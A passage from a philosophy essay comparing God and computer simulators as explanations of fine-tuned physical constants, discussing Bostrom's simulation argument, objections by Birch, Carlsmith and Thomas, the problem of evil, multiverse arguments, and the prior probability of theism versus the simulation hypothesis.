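Donahue's defence of fine-tuning comes close to the sceptical theism he criticises. Draper had suggested that our universe might contain more bad than good, given how much animals suffered before humans existed, and that a good designer would then have had reason not to make it. Donahue replied that we cannot gauge the total value of the universe. But he also thinks the fine-tuning argument would be undermined if, as some sceptical theists claim, we cannot judge the total value of complicated states of affairs. He could answer that he needs only a small chance that the total is positive. That may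 be enough when compared with 10⁻¹³⁶, but a sceptical theist could likewise answer that the argument needs only a small chance that God wants life.

### What simulators might want

People who believe in simulators don't need sceptical theism, because they need not think that simulators are good, but they do need some idea of what simulators want. In *Reality+*, Chalmers suggests that people who run simulated universes will often be more interested in those that contain life. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* (2024), he mentions science, engineering and prediction as reasons to run simulations at all. Dainton, in *Natural evil*, adds amusement and art. He also points out that perhaps only an all-knowing being could predict how a world with living things in it will develop, so anyone else would have to build the world and watch it to find out.

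Some of these motives don't favour life. Chalmers says that simulating many universes with different laws would help scientists understand which universes are possible. But if most possible universes are lifeless, as physicists have found when they vary our constants, most of these simulations would be lifeless too. White's charge of the inverse gambler's fallacy would then apply to this kind of simulator, as it does to simulators who choose constants at random. Fine-tuning is more clearly evidence for simulators who want inhabitants, although adding that wish to the hypothesis lowers its prior probability, as it does for God.

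Donahue objects that Chalmers's prediction is plausible only if "people" means human beings. Simulators in a universe with unfamiliar physics may not have evolved by natural selection, and we have little reason to think they share our interests. Donahue also doubts that simulators could explain fine-tuning if their own universe also needed fine-tuning.

This is Sober's doubt about God applied to programmers, and Donahue's reply to Sober should work here too. If the value of life gives an unknown cosmic designer a reason to create it, it gives alien programmers the same reason. We may even know slightly more about the programmers than about the designer, since they build computers, presumably to learn or do things they couldn't otherwise. None of this makes it probable that they are interested in life, but a one-in-a-billion chance would be as useful to someone who believes in simulators as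 it is to Rota.

### Small worlds and painted skies

Simulators who want to create people may not want to create a whole universe. In *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, Schwitzgebel (2024) puts the probability that we are in a simulation at 0.1 to 1 per cent. If we are in one, he thinks there is a substantial chance that it is small or brief. It might contain only a single city, where people who looked past the edge would see a false screen, and those who travelled past it would stop existing for a while and return with false memories of a trip. Or the simulation might have begun on 1 April 2024, with fossils and old buildings already in place.

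In *Reality+*, Chalmers argues that it is simpler to choose a few laws and let a whole universe run than to simulate one city and fake everything outside it. Schwitzgebel answers that simple laws are only one kind of simplicity, and that a city is simpler in another way because it contains far fewer objects and people than a planet. A planet would probably also take more computing power to simulate. Humans run many small simulations for games and research, and their simulations of the whole planet, such as climate models, don't include individual people.

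In his 2024 reply, Chalmers asks where the false memories would come from. If only New York exists, but he remembers a long video call with Schwitzgebel, who was apparently in California, something had to produce Schwitzgebel's half of the conversation. Chalmers thinks it would need to be close to a full simulation of Schwitzgebel. This Schwitzgebel would talk about his friends and colleagues, who would sometimes have to appear on screens too. A convincing simulation of New York would soon have to include much of the world's population. Simulators could avoid this by controlling people's thoughts directly, but Chalmers treats that as a different hypothesis. He expects a simulation either to cover most of the Earth or to be tiny, like one person thinking in a room for a few minutes.

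Chalmers then argues from the number of people in each kind of simulation. Suppose there are a million tiny simulations with one person each for every large one with a billion people. A thousand times as many people then live in large simulations as in tiny ones, so any given person is probably in a large one. Schwitzgebel gives this argument some weight but thinks the resources needed for large simulations might outweigh it. Chalmers replies that the ratio of a million to one already allows for this. He still thinks that if we are in a simulation, the probability that it is a small one is at least one in ten.

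Chalmers is more convincing about cities, but a simulation can be large in his sense and still not need fine-tuning. It has to include most of the Earth, but everything beyond the Solar System could be patterns of light, as Schwitzgebel notes. Unless there is life on other planets, such a simulation contains the same people as a whole universe, so counting people doesn't favour the whole universe either.

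How much fine-tuning the simulators need depends on what they compute. If they computed every atom on Earth from particle physics but showed the sky only as an image, they would need suitable particle masses, which contribute a factor of 10⁻⁴⁶ to Barnes's calculation, but could ignore the cosmological constant. If they programmed rocks and trees directly, they could ignore both.

Simulators who make only a small world might still make its physics look fine-tuned. If they show people a sky full of galaxies, they have a reason to supply constants that let galaxies form, because astronomers may otherwise notice that something is wrong. Suppose simulators have a 10 per cent chance of computing a whole universe and, if they do, a 50 per cent chance of giving it constants that lead to life. Suppose that otherwise they make a small world with people in it, who have a 20 per cent chance of finding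 life-permitting constants. The probability that somebody finds such constants is then 0.05 + 0.18 = 0.23, and nearly four-fifths of it comes from small worlds, which did not need fine-tuning to contain people.

God, like a simulator, could fake the sky we see. But many theists think a perfectly good being would not deceive people on such a scale. This gives them a reason, which believers in simulators lack, to take the physical constants at face value.

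### Suffering as evidence

The designer of our universe would also be responsible for a great deal of suffering, which is less surprising if the designer is indifferent or limited than if it is God. Schwitzgebel imagines simulators who treat us as lab animals, and an artist who thinks the work would be spoiled without the Holocaust. He thinks anyone able to build a world could probably intervene in it, for example by giving Hitler a heart attack. He concludes that we should hope there are no simulators, because it is worse for a child to die through murder or neglect than by accident.

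Chalmers sees this as the problem of evil applied to creators in general, and suspects that any creator of our world is morally imperfect at best. He says that the usual defences of God could be adapted to simulators and would be about as convincing. Swinburne argues that natural disasters give people opportunities for compassion, courage and generosity. Johnson replies that if a supervillain caused earthquakes with a giant laser to create such opportunities, we would lock him up. Theists need a defence of this kind, but the simulation hypothesis does not require simulators to be good.

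Suffering could therefore reverse the comparison between God and simulators. In the earlier example, life favoured God over simulators by a factor of 50. If suffering like ours is a hundred times more probable in a universe made by simulators than in one made by God, life and suffering together favour simulators by a factor of two. Nobody can defend these exact numbers, but anyone who takes the problem of evil seriously could reasonably accept a factor of a hundred. The same factor would barely affect the comparison between God and an undesigned universe, because the numbers there are much larger.

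*The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis* (Facal, 2024) argues that suffering counts against simulators as well as God. Only a cooperative species could build computers powerful enough to simulate our world, and cooperation requires concern for others. Humans have gradually extended this concern from their families and tribes to strangers, former slaves and animals. Facal expects simulators to have extended it to conscious beings in simulations, so they would not create a world full of disease and earthquakes.

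The evidence for this trend comes mostly from one species, humans, who still kill billions of animals for food every year. Facal, defending Bostrom's argument, also says that a civilisation might be unable to enforce a ban on simulations. It might be equally unable to enforce a ban on cruel ones, and then a few careless programmers would be enough to produce a world like ours. Still, if most simulators would be kind, suffering is some evidence for an unsimulated natural universe, where earthquakes can happen without anyone being cruel or careless.

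### Blaming the simulators

Dainton's proposal that simulators cause natural evils is what Crummett calls a "subsumption theodicy". A theodicy is an explanation of why God permits evil, and this kind treats apparently natural evils as the result of somebody's free choices. *The Omission Theodicy* (2025) lists two older versions, which attribute these evils either to fallen angels or to the sins of the first humans, which supposedly corrupted nature.

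Dainton finds it hard to believe that God designed our bodies, given that childhood cancers kill around 80,000 people a year. Elephants rarely get cancer, partly because they have twenty copies of a tumour-suppressing gene, while humans have one. He compares our simulators to the designers of *Grand Theft Auto*, who are responsible for the violence in the game. He prefers simulators to demons because science leaves little room for supernatural interference, and earthquakes in a simulation can still have their ordinary geological causes.

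Crummett thinks that believers in demons can answer this, because demons might have corrupted the laws of nature long ago, so that earthquakes now happen through ordinary geology. But he argues that fine-tuning counts against this explanation. If angels and demons had struggled over the laws and neither side had won, the result would be laws that neither side chose, and it would be very surprising if they happened to permit life. Simulators could have chosen life-permitting laws deliberately and not cared about the suffering.

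Johnson also connects natural evil with simulation, but as an argument against theists. He thinks it is inconsistent to claim that God exists, that God designed the laws of nature, and that natural disasters follow from those laws. Some theists reply that they already know God exists, so there must be a solution even if they can't find it. Johnson grants this for the sake of argument. If you knew through an infallible psychic link that your neighbour was incapable of murder, you could reasonably believe he was innocent despite overwhelming evidence against him.

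Theists who are certain that God exists, and who accept what geologists say about earthquakes, have to give up the claim that God designed our universe's laws. Johnson (2011), in *Natural Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, concludes that they must think our universe is most likely a computer simulation, a position he calls "very unpalatable".

Dainton thinks that theists could come to accept that they live in a simulation. He argues that they should be almost certain of it if they think simulations are possible and have no better explanation of natural evil, however unlikely our own descendants are to build simulations. God could still have made the base universe, with much less suffering in it. One objection is that a good God would never have let anyone create simulated worlds, given what the creators might do to the inhabitants. Dainton answers that people can already cause enormous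 suffering without simulations, and that most simulated lives may be well worth living.

Theists who accept this solution would have to look for God's work somewhere other than in our constants. Dainton suggests that some might see it in the laws of the base universe, which must allow someone to build machines that simulate worlds. But physicists cannot measure the constants there, so they cannot say whether those constants are fine-tuned.

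## Bostrom's simulation argument compared with fine-tuning reasoning

Bostrom's simulation argument starts from what computers may one day be able to do, not from the constants of nature. He assumes that a computer running the right program could be conscious, and that a technologically mature civilisation, which he calls "posthuman", would have vast computing power. *A Stranger Priority?* (Carlsmith, 2022) quotes his estimate that simulating human history, with shortcuts for everything outside people's heads, would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations. It also quotes his figure of about 10⁴² operations a second for a computer with the mass of a planet, which could therefore simulate our history at least a million times every second.

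Bostrom argues that at least one of three things must then be true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our stage survive to become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations run many simulations of their own past, which he calls "ancestor simulations".
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Bostrom (2025) stresses in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that the argument doesn't show which of its three propositions is true. He notes that people often tell him the answer is obvious, but they disagree about which one it is.

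### The fraction of people who live in simulations

The argument rests on a formula that Bostrom's 2003 paper did not explain. Chalmers reconstructs the reasoning in his *Online Appendices for Reality+*. Let H be the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman. Let p be the fraction of civilisations that become posthuman, and N the average number of ancestor simulations that each of these runs. The average civilisation then contributes H unsimulated people and pNH simulated ones, so the simulated fraction is

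pNH / (pNH + H) = pN / (pN + 1)

Suppose 1 per cent of civilisations become posthuman and each run an average of 1,000 simulations of their history. Then pN is 10, and there are 1,000 simulated histories for every 100 real ones. The simulated fraction is therefore 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

The fraction of observers who are simulated is close to zero only if pN is. N can be small if few posthuman civilisations want to simulate their ancestors, but those few could run so many simulations that pN would be close to zero only if p or the share of interested civilisations were very small. Suppose one civilisation in a million becomes posthuman, and one in a million of those wants ancestor simulations. If each of these ran 10¹² simulations, which would take a planet-sized computer less than twelve days, pN would be 1 and half of all observers would be simulated.

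*A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) reports a bug in the formula, which uses the same H for every civilisation. Carlsmith gives an example with two civilisations. One has only 10 people before it becomes posthuman, and then runs 1,000 simulations of them. The other has a billion people and runs none. Half of the civilisations become posthuman, so pN is 500 and the formula gives 500/501 as the fraction of people who live in simulations. The true fraction is about one in 100,000.

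Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs. The first assumes that civilisations that don't run many simulations have, on average, no more than a million times as many people as those that do. About 100 billion humans have been born so far. If that is typical of civilisations that run many simulations, the assumption fails only if the others average more than 100 million billion people each. A population of 20 billion would take about 100 million years to reach that total.

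The second repair counts only people at our place in history, such as the person whose birth was the billionth closest to the invention of the 1-megahertz processor. A history contains at most one such person, no matter how long it lasts. *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments* argues that both repairs contain errors, and that the corrected arguments are much less impressive.

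Chalmers makes further corrections, some of them minor. For instance, many simulations would cover only part of a civilisation's history, but he thinks the numbers are so large that the fraction of simulated people would usually stay high. A more serious problem is that posthumans might create many unsimulated beings with experiences like ours, perhaps by restaging human history with biological people on other planets or by building robots. The argument must therefore also assume that simulated people would outnumber these beings.

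He also points out that Bostrom's conclusion doesn't strictly follow when the third alternative reads "we are almost certainly living in a computer simulation". Suppose someone tosses a coin out of your sight and, if it lands tails, gives you a lottery ticket from a batch in which 999 out of 1,000 win. Even if it landed tails, you should put your chances of having won at about one half, because you don't know how it landed. So it would be wrong to say that either it landed heads or you should be almost certain that you have won. You should be almost certain only that *either it landed heads or you have won*. Similarly, Bostrom can conclude that we should be almost certain that either we are simulated or something keeps simulated people from being the majority. Chalmers calls such obstacles "sim blockers". Besides Bostrom's two, they include the possibility that simulated people cannot be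 conscious, that simulating them takes too much computing power, or that simulators choose not to make conscious ones.

### From a fraction to a credence

Bostrom needs what he calls a "bland indifference principle" to get from the claim that almost everyone like us is simulated to the conclusion that we probably are. Suppose we know that a fraction x of observers with experiences like ours live in simulations, and nothing indicates that our own experiences are more or less likely than theirs to be simulated. Our credence (degree of belief) that we live in a simulation should be x. He compares this to a stretch of DNA that 60 per cent of people carry and that has no noticeable effects. If you know nothing else about whether you carry it, your credence that you do should be 0.6.

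The principle doesn't determine x, but it limits how we can divide our credence among the three alternatives. Someone who gives the first two a combined 70 per cent has to give at least about 30 per cent to living in a simulation. One might reply that we could be living before anyone has run simulations. Bostrom answers that if most people like us are simulated and they all guess this, almost all of them are wrong.

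Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, distinguishes four readings of the principle and argues that none of them supports Bostrom's conclusion. One worry is that your evidence may include more than how things look to you. If you are looking at a wooden desk, it may include the desk itself. Someone in a simulation might have exactly the same experience without having that evidence, so you would have a reason to think you are not simulated.

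Chalmers replies with an example about zoos. Suppose you know that nine out of ten zebras in zoos are holograms. When you see one, you should be 90 per cent confident that it is a hologram, even if it happens to be real. Likewise, if you knew that nine out of ten people with your experiences were simulated, you should be 90 per cent confident that you are simulated, even though you see the desk. This seems right, but in the example you know the fraction, and nobody knows what fraction of people are simulated.

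### Why neither argument needs the other

Bostrom's argument uses forecasts about technology to estimate what fraction of observers are simulated, while the fine-tuning argument compares how probable life is with and without a designer. If physicists discovered that almost any constants permit life, the fine-tuning argument would fail, because life would be about as probable without a designer as with one. Bostrom's estimate would stay the same, because his formula doesn't include the constants.

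If physicists proved that no computer in a universe like ours could simulate a mind, Bostrom's argument would fail, because no civilisation with our physics could run the simulations it depends on. The fine-tuning argument for simulators would survive. Simulators in a universe whose physics allowed more powerful computers could still have chosen our constants, and life would still be far more probable if they had than if nobody had. Both arguments assume that a simulated person can be conscious.

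The two arguments also suit different kinds of simulation. Fine-tuning matters to simulators who compute a whole universe from its constants, but Bostrom's simulators can leave out the inside of the Earth, show the stars in very little detail, and edit people's memories if anyone notices a mistake. Even if some simulators could compute a whole universe, he thinks it unlikely that we live in one of those simulations, because the same computing power could run a far larger number of simplified ones. Anyone who uses his argument to set the prior for simulators, and then counts fine-tuning as evidence for them, would have to check that both steps are about the same simulators.

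### Birch's objection

Bostrom's forecasts depend on ordinary physics, which we learned by observing the world. Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, objects that Bostrom relies on this evidence selectively. Bostrom has to trust what scientists say about the limits of computing in order to argue for the three alternatives. But he can use the indifference principle only by assuming that we have no evidence against being simulated, so we cannot even take for granted that we have two physical hands. Yet our evidence about our hands seems at least as good as our evidence about planet-sized computers.

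Birch considers what Bostrom could give up. If we have good evidence that we have physical hands, the three alternatives may still hold, but the indifference principle no longer applies. If we don't have good evidence about computing, the argument loses its basis. Bostrom could also deny that the evidence about hands is at least as good as the evidence about computing. He might argue that a simulated computer can't be more powerful than the real one that runs it, so powerful computers in our world would show that there are powerful computers outside it. But the simulators could make it look to us as if powerful computers exist without building them. Birch concludes that the only thing simulated people could be sure of about computing outside the simulation is that somebody managed to run at least one simulation.

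In the FAQ, Bostrom replies by considering both cases. If we are not in a simulation, we can take our evidence about computing at face value and the original reasoning works. If we are in a simulation, he says, the third alternative is true anyway. Bostrom had already argued along these lines in a 2008 version of the FAQ, to which Birch's paper responds. But our being simulated wouldn't mean that most people are, since it might take a computer the size of a galaxy to simulate just one person. So Bostrom can show only that *if* we are not simulated, one of the three alternatives holds. Birch denied that this weaker claim has the same consequences for our credence.

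Birch argued this with a variation on the DNA example. You hear that 60 per cent of people carry the sequence, but also that only non-carriers can rely on getting the true figure. Birch saw no reason why your credence that you carry it should be at least 0.6. In a LessWrong forum thread named after his paper, a commenter called Benja showed that Birch was wrong about the corresponding principle for simulations, and the proof also works for DNA. If the figure is true, your credence should be 0.6 by the principle Birch accepts. If it is false, you must be a carrier, so your credence should be 1. Since you don't know which, your credence should be somewhere between 0.6 and 1.

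Birch acknowledged the error and added a condition to his principle, that our evidence about the fraction is accurate, which he thought much more likely if we are not simulated. But if our evidence indicates that the fraction is x, it is accurate exactly when the fraction *is* x, so the condition adds nothing. As Benja replied, Birch has to reject the original indifference principle instead, and to do that he has to name something we observe that almost no simulated people would. Physical hands might qualify if Weatherson's worry about evidence is sound, but Chalmers's zebra example suggests that they wouldn't settle the matter.

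### Carlsmith's version

Carlsmith thinks the objection has some force against Bostrom's argument as written, but that the best version doesn't need the forecasts. He illustrates the problem with an office worker who hears a broadcast from a government that has always been reliable. The government announces that future computers will be able to run a billion ancestor simulations, and that it will run them. It also announces that the stars are real, and that simulating them would cost far too much. A worker who believes all of this should think they are one of the few unsimulated people in a history full of simulated ones. Bostrom wants to rule out this belief, but it seems arbitrary to trust the part about computing and doubt the part about the stars.

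In his version, Carlsmith argues only that we can't give much credence to being unsimulated *in a world where almost everyone like us is simulated*. He makes no claim about how powerful computers will be. Suppose you give a 20 per cent probability to there being 999,999 simulated people like you for each unsimulated one. Then the probability you give to the world being like that and you being unsimulated can be at most one in five million.

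This works for any group you belong to, as long as the rest of your evidence doesn't help you tell whether you are one of its simulated members. Imagine that God puts nine simulated people and one unsimulated person in identical white rooms and writes a different random number on each person's hand. You see a 3. Nobody else has that number, but seeing it gives you no evidence about whether you are simulated. Carlsmith thinks that most of our evidence is like this. For example, perhaps nobody in an ancestor simulation owns exactly the same books as you, but your collection is no more typical of unsimulated people than of simulated ones.

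He suspects that the argument applies even if our descendants will simulate only intelligent squid. We are not squid, but we could be humans simulated by lions, and wrongly expect that our own descendants will simulate squid.

Dropping the forecasts weakens the conclusion. If you thought there was a 20 per cent chance that most people like you are simulated, you could accept a 20 per cent chance of being simulated yourself, or you could decide that simulated people are almost certainly rare after all. Carlsmith calls the second response dogmatic, like assuming that a button for creating simulations must be broken because you would probably be simulated if it worked. But he doesn't claim to know how people should revise their credences overall.

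### Thomas's expected ratio

Thomas (2021), in *Simulation Expectation*, keeps the forecasts but uses them only on the assumption that we are not simulated. On that assumption we can trust our evidence about computing, so the argument avoids Birch's objection. Thomas also shows that the argument needs only a high *expected* ratio of simulated to unsimulated people if we are unsimulated, so simulated people don't have to be probable.

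In Thomas's example, someone thinks that if they are unsimulated, there is a 90 per cent chance that no simulated people like them ever exist, and a 10 per cent chance that there are 100 for every unsimulated person. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. These chances give being unsimulated a weight of 9 in a world without simulations and 1 in a world with them. By the indifference principle, being simulated in the second world must have 100 times the weight of being unsimulated there, or 100. The weights total 100 for being simulated and 10 for being unsimulated, so the person should be about 91 per cent confident that they are simulated.

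Carlsmith shows how strange the results can be with a case in which simulations seem to require an impossible amount of resources, everyone on Earth has sworn never to run one, and an asteroid is about to kill us all. Expert forecasters, who assume they are not simulated, still allow a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity survives and runs a billion billion ancestor simulations. On Thomas's reasoning, we would then almost certainly be simulated.

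Carlsmith's way out is to change the forecasts for a world in which we are unsimulated. In Thomas's example, someone could keep the 90 per cent for a world without simulations and transfer nearly all of the other 10 per cent to being simulated. They would then be only about 10 per cent confident that they are simulated, and they would still obey the indifference principle. The answer is 91 per cent if the original 10 per cent is the chance of simulations given that we are unsimulated, and 10 per cent if it is the chance overall. Thomas can say that forecasts about our descendants naturally assume we are unsimulated, because forecasters take the world to be as it appears. Carlsmith can answer that anyone who accepts the indifference principle has to revise those forecasts somewhere.

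Thomas worries more about another problem. We seem to know that the universe is over 10 billion years old and mostly lifeless. Most simulators would probably not simulate all that emptiness, because a small inhabited region would take less computing power. So if we do know this, we have good evidence that we are not simulated. Thomas tentatively suggests that we know only that the universe *looks* vast and lifeless, as it also would if only a small region were simulated.

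Running simulations ourselves might not show that we live in one either. Suppose people in the base universe create 100 simulated worlds, and the people in each of those create 100 more, none of which contain simulations. About 1 per cent of the simulated worlds then contain simulations, but the base universe certainly does. Finding that our world contains simulations would raise the odds that it is the base universe by a factor of about 100.

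### Simulators with physics like ours

If we live in a simulation, the computer running it is in another universe. The physicist Max Tegmark, whom Carlsmith quotes, objects that we know "essentially nothing" about computing resources there. So Bostrom's forecasts can be evidence for simulators only if computing in their universe works roughly as it seems to in ours.

Carlsmith shows how strong this restriction is. Suppose you are 99 per cent confident that Bostrom's claims about computing are true, and you think that if they are, there is a one in three chance that we are simulated. You then give a probability of 33 per cent to our having simulators whose universe fits the claims. Even if you give all of the remaining 1 per cent to simulators whose universe doesn't fit them, the first kind accounts for 33 of the 34 per cent probability that we are simulated.

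Ancestor simulations fit this picture well, since their physics would copy the simulators' own. In the LessWrong thread, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks that nobody trying to simulate intelligent beings with as little computation as possible would have chosen our laws of physics. But simulators who evolved in a universe with quantum theory and relativity might well run approximations of it that require less computation.

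The simulators in Bostrom's argument would have copied the constants of their own universe rather than chosen constants to permit life, and one could ask why the constants of that universe permit it. Simulators with very different physics might have chosen our constants freely, but Bostrom's forecasts give us no reason to think that such simulators exist.

### From a multiverse to simulated universes

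A multiverse might contain both kinds of simulators. In *Fine-Tuning and the Multiverse Argument Against Naturalism*, Miksa (2024) quotes the physicist Paul Davies, who wrote in 2008 that people who accept limitless unobservable universes can't exclude limitless simulated ones and "have every reason to rule them in". If there are enough habitable universes, somebody in one of them will probably build the necessary computers.

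A multiverse doesn't by itself make it more probable that we are simulated. The number of universes doesn't appear in Bostrom's formula, because a larger multiverse contains more unsimulated people too. But a multiverse does make it much less likely that there are no simulations at all. If we are the only civilisation, there may never be any simulations, because we don't run them. Among a huge number of civilisations, a few that run many simulations can make simulated histories outnumber real ones, even if the rest run none. If one in a million ran 10¹² ancestor simulations and the rest ran none, there would be an average of a million simulated histories for every real one.

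A multiverse would also make Thomas's conclusion harder to avoid. Suppose that a tenth of habitable universes have 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one, the rest have no simulations, and all have equally many unsimulated people. Simulated people would then outnumber unsimulated people by 10 to 1 across the multiverse. Because this ratio would be a fact about the multiverse and not just an expectation about our future, Bostrom's original principle would directly give the 91 per cent probability that we are simulated. Someone who rejected this result would have to deny that so many universes contain simulations, which they could do because nobody has observed other universes.

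Miksa develops Davies's point into an argument against naturalists who explain fine-tuning with a multiverse. Some simulators might give people false memories, or make only one person conscious. A large enough multiverse would also contain "Boltzmann brains", which form by chance from particles and briefly have experiences like ours. Nobody knows how many observers are deceived in these ways. Miksa compares this to using a phone's calculator that a virus may have made unreliable. Someone with no idea how likely that is should neither trust nor distrust the result. Miksa concludes that naturalists who believe in a multiverse should likewise be agnostic about their senses, memories and reasoning, and therefore about naturalism, since they used these to arrive at it.

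One reply is that deceived observers may be a tiny minority. Miksa answers that nobody can know this, and suggests that if there are infinitely many deceived and undeceived observers, the chance of being deceived might be 50 per cent, like the chance that a whole number is even. But there are infinitely many multiples of ten, and nobody would put the chance of picking one at 50 per cent. Bostrom suggests measuring density instead, by finding the limit that the fraction of deceived observers inside a sphere approaches as the sphere grows. Miksa allows that the shares may be unequal, but says we would then have no idea what they are.

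The physicist Sean Carroll raises a different difficulty for people who think they are probably Boltzmann brains. If they are right, they have no reason to trust the physics that led them to think so. Miksa replies that a belief can undermine itself in this way and still be true, and that the naturalist can escape only by giving up either naturalism or the multiverse. But a naturalist could keep both by rejecting only the kinds of multiverse in which most observers are deceived. They would still have to explain how they know ours isn't one of those.

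Even if they reject Miksa's argument, naturalists who turned to a multiverse to avoid positing a designer, and who think that computers can be conscious, have to take seriously the possibility that our universe has designers. The existence of such designers wouldn't refute naturalism, but the theories that made a multiverse plausible, such as inflation and string theory, might then describe only the simulated world. To rule this out, naturalists need some reason to think that simulated people are rare throughout the multiverse. Theists who believe in many inhabited worlds need one too, unless they think God would prevent anyone from making simulations.

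## Which designer is more probable before the evidence?

If God and simulators were equally likely to make a universe like ours, their likelihoods would cancel out in Bayes' theorem, leaving the odds between them unchanged. The likelihoods may not be exactly equal. In the earlier examples, they favoured God by a factor of 50, or simulators by a factor of two once suffering was also counted, but people's priors can easily differ by much more than that.

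Scientists also have to choose between hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. Call an emerald "grue" if it is green and first observed before midnight tonight, or blue and first observed later. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore have the same likelihood, but only the first predicts that emeralds first observed tomorrow will be green. Anyone who expects green ones must have given that hypothesis a higher prior. Miller (2018) argues in *The intrinsic probability of theism* that every method of choosing between theories needs some preference of this kind. Philosophers often call whatever justifies the preference "simplicity", but they disagree about what simplicity is.

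### Power without exceptions

Swinburne thinks theism is simple because God has no limits. A finite limit raises the question of why it lies where it does. Similarly, he says, it is simpler to suppose that a particle has no mass than a mass of 0.34127 units, and scientists assumed that light travels infinitely fast until measurements showed otherwise. An all-powerful God would therefore be more probable, before any evidence, than a god who can rearrange matter but not create it.

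Miller (2015), in *Is theism a simple hypothesis?*, reviews the objections. Jeremy Gwiazda points out that many people rejected an infinite speed of light even when no measurement counted against it, and that some who accepted it may only have been unwilling to contradict Aristotle. He also notes that Swinburne elsewhere seems to treat the number 1 as no less simple than 0. A being with exactly one unit of power would then be as simple as God, though Miller replies that such a being could hardly make a universe. M. C. Bradley adds that unlimited power raises the question of why it isn't finite. Mathematicians also recognise an endless series of infinities, each larger than the one before, so "infinite knowledge" does not pick out a single simple amount.

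Miller's own argument avoids these problems by appealing to the absence of exceptions. The hypothesis "all protons have the same charge" has almost the same likelihood as "all protons except one have the same charge", because physicists have examined so few of the universe's protons that they would almost certainly have missed a single odd one. The odd one could be any proton in the universe, and there could also be two or three odd ones. Yet physicists think the law without exceptions is more probable than all these alternatives put together. Since the evidence hardly favours it, its prior must have been higher than theirs combined.

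Mark Wynn objected that there is only one way to have every power but countless ways to lack some, so a limited designer should be more probable than an unlimited one. Miller replies that the same reasoning would lead us to expect some proton to differ from the rest. He compares a god who can do everything except scratch his left ear to a law with one exception.

This is a good answer to someone who proposes a god with an arbitrary gap in its powers, but a much weaker one to someone who proposes simulators. Miller says that a restriction makes a hypothesis much less simple only if the restriction needs explaining and every available explanation is contrived. Simulators have limits for the ordinary reason that their computers are finite and their universe has its own laws. Similarly, nobody thinks it would be simpler to suppose that humans can lift any weight. The simulation hypothesis may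 still have a low prior, but that would be because of its other assumptions.

### Familiar kinds and fundamental kinds

People who prefer simulators can appeal to a different sort of simplicity. Goff (2018), in *Did the universe design itself?*, distinguishes between the number of things in a theory and the number of kinds of thing. A theory with more electrons than an otherwise identical one is slightly less economical, but philosophers usually count an extra kind of particle as a bigger drawback. Goff objects that theism adds a necessary, immaterial being to a contingent, physical universe. Simulators would be living things with computers, which is why Mizrahi thinks they are the simpler explanation.

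Swinburne replies that God is a person, and we already know about persons. This is not very convincing, since all the persons we know of have bodies. Miller argues more convincingly that someone who has no evidence yet is no more familiar with computers than with gods, and can only ask how many *fundamental* kinds of thing a theory needs. Biologists recognise huge numbers of species without making physics any more complicated, because all species consist of the same few kinds of particle. Theism has one fundamental kind, a person, and Swinburne argues that we should expect the other kinds if God exists.

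Counting only what is fundamental also helps the simulation hypothesis. If the base universe produced a civilisation that built the computer, only that universe and its laws are fundamental, so the civilisation and the computer don't count as extra assumptions. But few imaginable universes would produce anyone who builds such a computer. The hypothesis has to add that the base universe did, which lowers its prior probability.

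Goff argues that God's knowledge makes theism less simple than it looks. "God knows everything" is a short statement, but a mind that knew everything would need an enormous number of mental representations. Miller answers that a theory can be simple even if what it describes is not. Newton's laws are short, but together with a starting arrangement of matter they have endless complicated consequences. The success of this reply depends on whether God's knowledge follows from something simpler or is one of the theory's assumptions.

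### Modesty and coherence

Draper thinks all these kinds of simplicity reduce to two, modesty and coherence. A hypothesis is modest if it has little content, which makes it more probable because each further claim could be wrong. It is coherent if its parts make one another more probable. "All protons have the same charge" is not at all modest, since it covers every proton, but it is very coherent, because what is true of most protons is probably true of the rest.

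Theism does well on coherence. Unlimited power, unlimited knowledge and perfect goodness form a uniform set, and Swinburne argues that unlimited power more or less implies the other two. Theism has more difficulty with modesty, because it makes many specific claims. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atheism and Agnosticism* entry, Draper compares two very broad hypotheses. Source physicalism says the physical world came first and produced all minds, while source idealism says minds came first and produced everything physical. Draper considers them equally probable before any evidence because they mirror each other, so neither can have a probability above one half. Theism is a version of source idealism that adds that there was a single mind, which was eternal, all-powerful, all-knowing and morally perfect. If any of these additions is false, so is theism. Draper concludes that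 theism is many times less probable than source idealism, and therefore many times less probable than source physicalism.

Natural simulators would be compatible with source physicalism, because matter in the base universe would have produced them before they made our physical world. But Draper's argument does not show that they are more probable than God, because it compares God with source physicalism as a whole. The simulation hypothesis is a specific and therefore risky version of source physicalism, just as theism is a specific version of source idealism. It adds that the base universe contains intelligent life, that this life built enormous computers, that computers can be conscious and that somebody ran a universe like ours. These claims only partly support one another. A civilisation with enormous computers will probably simulate something, but the existence of such computers does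 not make it more likely that a computer can be conscious.

Simulators may still help Draper's argument, which also requires that the evidence as a whole doesn't favour theism over source physicalism. Fine-tuning appears to favour theism enormously, but the likelihood of source physicalism is an average over all its versions, weighted by their probabilities. If the versions with simulators who want life have even a millionth of the total probability, the average cannot be much below one in a million, however unlikely life is in an undesigned universe. Draper could then hope that other evidence, such as the amount of suffering, offsets theism's remaining advantage.

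Theism seems more coherent than the simulation hypothesis. It is much harder to say which is more modest, because nobody has a scale for comparing the claim that the designer is morally perfect with the claim that the designer built a computer that can run a universe.

Poston (2020), in *The intrinsic probability of grand explanatory theories*, tries to avoid relying on simplicity by listing the plausible grand explanations of the universe. He finds three: theism, atheism and axiarchism, the view that things exist because it is good that they should. Splitting the probability equally among them would give theism one third, far more than Draper allows. Simulators would get no share of their own, since they could exist whichever of the three is true.

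Equal splits depend on how one divides the possibilities, though. Suppose a factory makes cubes up to 2 centimetres wide. If every width is equally probable, half the cubes are less than 1 centimetre wide, but if every volume is equally probable, only an eighth of them are. Similarly, listing atheism with one universe and atheism with many universes separately would reduce theism's share in an equal split from a third to a quarter.

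### A demon with a favourite sequence

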